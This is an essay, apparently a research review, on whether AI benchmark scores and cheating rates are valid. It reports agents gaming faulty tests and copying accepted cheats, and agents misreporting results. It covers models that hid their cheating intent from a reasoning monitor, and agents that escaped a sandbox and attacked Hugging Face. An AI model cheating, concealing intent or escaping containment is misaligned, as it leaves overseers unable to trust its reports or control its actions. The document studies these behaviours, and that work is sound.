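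Not all of the jump from 7 to 94 percent comes from the teammate. The team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. A later experiment separated the two influences by varying only how many accepted cheats the file contained:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One accepted cheat |
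|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

So a single example still had a large effect on all three, but none on Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Later agents could learn from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed, or how to do it. Permission clearly matters, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying, but only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains code that gets past the test, which the next agent can copy. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread.

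Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if nothing had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent if something had. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours, and one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

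The habit only partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

These experiments leave an honest agent no way to pass, and most start with a cheat the researcher planted. Real tasks usually have an honest solution, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But they give reason to doubt that an agent's record alone predicts its behaviour in a team.

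### Three scores from the same runs

Cheating makes a published score ambiguous even when the benchmark's questions are sound and new. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score highly on eight major agent benchmarks without solving the tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* that designers must make benchmarks secure from the start.

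Audits of ordinary runs show that agents do raise their scores without doing the task. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditor classified 63 percent of the successes as coming from retrieving a known solution. At that rate, a model that scored 80 percent would have worked out only about 30 percent of the tasks itself, though it might have solved some of the others if it had been unable to look up the solutions.

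Evaluators who catch such runs still have to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 20:

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% |
| Leave out | 63% |
| Count as successes | 70% |

If the evaluators have caught every cheat, the agent's ability without cheating lies somewhere between the first and last figures. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80. Agents tend to cheat more on harder tasks, so this probably overstates their ability.

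When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs removed some of the most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

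Counting cheats as failures is the best rule for a leaderboard because it removes the benefit of cheating. The rule is less suitable for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a model that cheats on a long task may also be able to complete it properly, and the rule would hide that ability.

### Catching the runs that cheat

Evaluators can't find out whether a model cheated just by asking it. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating afterwards, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

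AISI therefore uses an AI monitor that reads the full record of each run, and people review the transcripts behind its published results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built a similar tool to search its old transcripts. CAISI's reviewers checked each reported case by hand. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, warns that the tool may have missed some cases, and AISI likewise treats its own rates as lower bounds.

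Human review of flagged runs matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of runs that cheat and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs cheat, it will flag 8 of them and about 20 honest runs, so most of the flagged runs will be honest. If half the runs cheated, it would flag 400 of them and only 10 honest ones.

How well AI judges detect this behavior depends on how clear the case is. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective on unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both human inspection and AI judges as potentially unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method accurately measures the use of those loopholes, but not of unplanned ones.

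Developers may also be tempted to use a good monitor as a training signal, which makes it a target for agents to optimise against. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to.

### From staged scenarios to daily work

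Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would have about eight cheats a day. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the rest will have a rate of 4 percent. A company whose work resembles that scenario would see cheating constantly, while another company might never see it.

Agents could cheat more often in real projects than in staged tests, for several reasons. Real projects can be longer and harder, and Rogero cites findings that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. Agents may also find a colleague's accepted shortcut in the project's files. And some models reason explicitly about how a grader will judge them, so a low rate of cheating in a test could be partly because they detected the test. But real rates could also be lower,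 because test designers deliberately include opportunities to cheat that many everyday tasks lack.

The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the benchmark. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2 percent of sessions. Transluce looked for a broader range of misconduct than Gray Swan did, so their rates aren't comparable. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607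 public complaints about agents, 217 of which an AI classifier labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

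## Whether benchmark scores predict useful work

Staged tests of cheating help a company only if agents behave similarly on its own projects, and tests of ability have the same problem. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring model hopes it will also do the buyer's work best, and a forecaster who projects scores into next year assumes that useful work will rise with them. Either could be wrong even if the questions are new, the grader is fair and no agent cheats.

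### Measuring the right thing and predicting the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it does, and tests can fail this standard in simple ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an evaluation of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of one set of airline booking tasks. Presumably the right outcome in the tasks it passed was to leave the booking unchanged, so doing nothing earned the same grade as a sensible refusal.

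Predictive validity is how well test scores predict a result outside the test. Suppose a company looks up eight models' benchmark scores and then gives each model the same 100 customer requests. If the models with higher scores also resolve more requests, the benchmark has predictive validity for that company.

A benchmark can predict how well a model does useful work without measuring the skills that work requires. Models that know more history also tend to write better code, because larger and better training runs improve both. A history quiz would therefore predict coding ability fairly well across today's models. The prediction would fail once a developer trained a model specifically for the quiz, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

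Many benchmarks come with no evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found such evidence for only 53.4 percent. Only 16.0 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

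### Two tests of the same leaderboard

Leaderboards now list benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) calls these economic benchmarks. They deserve a separate column only if a buyer can learn something from them that a general score doesn't show. Zhu tested this using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard taken on 6 July 2026. It had usable data on 421 model configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two) and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

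The structural test looked for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, partly because newer models do better at nearly everything. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. If the economic benchmarks measured a distinct ability, they should then have formed a separate group, but they did not.

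For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either a single general index or three factors, each a different weighted mix of the scores. The three factors predicted modestly better, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. This advantage reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods instead of the linear ones, which fitted best.

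The two results are compatible. The structural test checks whether economic benchmarks measure an ability that other benchmarks don't, while the predictive test checks whether one number is enough to predict scores, and the answer to both can be no. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one number did, so the extra abilities seem to matter for both academic and economic tests. For example, if one of them is keeping track of long instructions, it would help a model write a business report and answer questions about a long scientific paper.

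A buyer should therefore look at several scores rather than one index, but has little reason to trust a score just because its label mentions the economy. Zhu's predictive test was also fairly easy, since it predicted scores on each economic benchmark from other benchmark scores, including those on the other three economic benchmarks. Neither test compared benchmark scores with work that anyone had paid for.

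### Tasks taken from paid work

Designers can try to close that gap by building a benchmark from paid work. OpenAI did this with GDPval, released in September 2025. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, selecting those that involve mostly computer work and pay high total wages. Experienced professionals turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

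When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December. Artificial Analysis now gives GDPval scores as Elo ratings, like those on Chatbot Arena. These ratings can still distinguish models after most of them beat the professionals, but they don't show buyers how often a model's work is good enough to use.

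The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, has a stricter standard. Its 240 projects come from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, game design and video. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work. In the first round, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

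Two benchmarks of paid work can give a buyer opposite impressions of the same model. That autumn, GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals in about 40 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. The freelance projects usually take longer and often require video or 3D models, whereas most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do today.

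Benchmark designers also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. It leaves out government and real estate. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

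Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models. An economist estimating how much of today's work AI could do would need a selection closer to GDPval's, and a software company should look at the software tasks alone.

### Why two-thirds of a job may be worth little

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff score the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

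The errors were often ones of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

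*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the employee standard.

A simple calculation shows how a score can rise a long way before anyone can hand over the work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, a model meets each with the same probability, and the results are independent. The task is finished only if the model meets all 20:

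| Requirements met | Tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the score from 65 to 90 percent would still leave seven tasks in eight needing fixes, while the smaller rise from 90 to 99 percent would increase the share of finished tasks from 12 to 82 percent. Real requirements aren't independent, and a partly finished task can still save time, so the true difference is probably less extreme. Even so, a score could rise steadily with little practical benefit for a while and then with a great deal.

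Epoch removed one task, basic chart-making, from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the average score will understate the models' progress.

### Work with and without quick feedback

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. METR found a similar split in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Agents did worse on tasks that called for judgement and gave no quick feedback.

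METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

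One likely explanation is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score code and mathematics within minutes, but nobody can judge a new research direction that quickly. The tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks will tend to contain the work on which models have improved most, even if no developer trains for a particular test.

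In OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work, AI agents' results varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The coding result is a reason to doubt that AI is simply good at code and bad at everything else. Programs can check code, but a large internal system may have requirements that no test covers. Maintainers similarly rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

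### From benchmark hours to office minutes

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the widest published gap between benchmark scores and real work. Naam compared 80 percent time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. For the same models, the horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, he inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

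Part of this gap may come from the comparison. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement, and it is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Critics also told Naam that some real tasks may be impossible, for example because the person who assigned them left out something essential.

Impossible tasks matter more for an 80 percent horizon than for a 50 percent one. If a share q of tasks is impossible, METR's curve becomes

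chance of success = (1 − q) / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Take a model with h = 10 hours and a slope β of 0.6:

| | No impossible tasks | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 10 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

The model is equally capable in both columns. When 15 percent of tasks are impossible, it has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it can do only if they are very short. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI's agents also succeed on 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests they are useful for more than 12-minute jobs.

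Naam bases his case on the size of the gap and on his finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the whole curve and could slow its growth at the 80 percent level, so the 50 percent figures would be a better test of his claim about growth.

METR's time horizons are rough even on its own tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be about 4 hours or 23. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons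 by 28 to 47 percent.

Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly at this kind of task, but much weaker evidence of how long a job a manager can safely give them.

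### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Predictive validity also matters for claims that AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion:

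| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

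*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about its meaning.

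The claim covers only "well-specified tasks", a limit AP (2026) left out when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. An index can rise twice as fast while work that depends on judgement improves at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some reason to suspect this, because the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure, on which models had no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule it out.

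In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace because research has many other bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton found the same pattern in ordinary software companies, where agents raised the number of pull requests far more than the amount of finished work.

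### Advances that the scores got right

Some people have also been wrong to dismiss rising scores. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open problems showed that the steep rise in FrontierMath scores was a real advance, not just a result of leaked answers.

Forecasters who relied on benchmark scores have sometimes underestimated progress. When Cotra made her forecasts early this year, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and agents were doing better on some large software projects than their measured horizons suggested.

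AI has also improved at open-ended work. In February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, which failed every task. By October, models met about two-thirds of the requirements in Epoch's larger collection of tasks and had taken over part of its chart-making. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September, on schedule. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result, but few people would have expected even a narrow version of such a system from the models of two years earlier.

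These cases are consistent with the disappointing ones if benchmark scores show the direction of progress better than the level of usefulness. A forecaster can reasonably infer from a large rise in scores that the next models will do more real work. A buyer deciding whether a model can do a particular job without supervision will learn much more from trying it on a few dozen past examples of that job than from its scores.

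### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers also publish safety scores, which people use to decide whether a model is fit for release. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether such scores measured anything separate from general ability. They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score and correlated it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model that knows more will repeat fewer of them.

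Such a score can still describe something that users want, since false answers do harm whatever their cause. The difficulty comes when a company presents a higher score as a result of its safety work. It might have got the same rise by training a larger model. A fairer measure would be

safety gain = score − score expected from a model of that capability

Suppose models of a certain capability usually score 80 on a truthfulness test, and a new model of that capability scores 82. Only the extra 2 points could be a sign of better safety work, even if the developer's previous, weaker model scored 65.

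Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge because they knew more of it. A company that averaged this score with one for truthfulness could report no change while its models became both more truthful and more dangerous.

The cheating rates Gray Swan published in December seem more distinct from general ability. The two models that lead Epoch's capability index rarely cheated, but among weaker models, some cheated just as rarely and others cheated in more than half of their runs. This is good evidence that the test measures more than general ability, but not that it predicts behaviour in a company's own projects.

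Safety benchmarks can also miss the most important dangers. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies that concern European regulators. Hallucination, or making things up, accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for another 31.2 percent. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A model could earn an excellent average on those benchmarks even if no one had tested it for the ways people might lose control of it.

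### Comparing scores with work that people asked for

Most of the studies so far lack an outside result to compare with the benchmark scores. Wan and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhu, came closer by testing whether benchmarks for particular occupations predict GDPval scores better than general benchmarks do. The occupation-specific benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well in most comparisons, but the study covered only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.9. With 50 models, the range would narrow to between about 0.4 and 0.75.

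A better study would use tasks that employees had already decided to delegate. Several companies could each draw 400 at random from their records, so that nobody chose tasks because they were easy to grade. Every new model would attempt all of them. The people who had requested the work would accept, revise or reject it and record how long that took. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on a company's acceptance rate would be about 5 percentage points. Skilled people should attempt some of the same tasks to estimate how many are impossible as written.

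Forecasters would use each model's benchmark scores to predict its acceptance rate before the results came in, with separate predictions for tasks with and without quick feedback. If the predictions held for both groups over several generations of models, critics such as Naam would have overstated the problem. If they held only where feedback is quick, scores would be a good guide for coding and mathematics but a poor one for management or research planning. Acceptance rates might also stay low as scores climbed, then rise suddenly, as in the example of the 20 requirements. A forecaster who had relied only on past acceptance rates would not have predicted that rise.

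OpenAI and Google already publish some data of this kind, and Naam wants Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic could publish acceptance rates by type and length of task without revealing much about how it trains its models. Readers could then see whether the doubled pace that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores also holds for the work its employees ask for.
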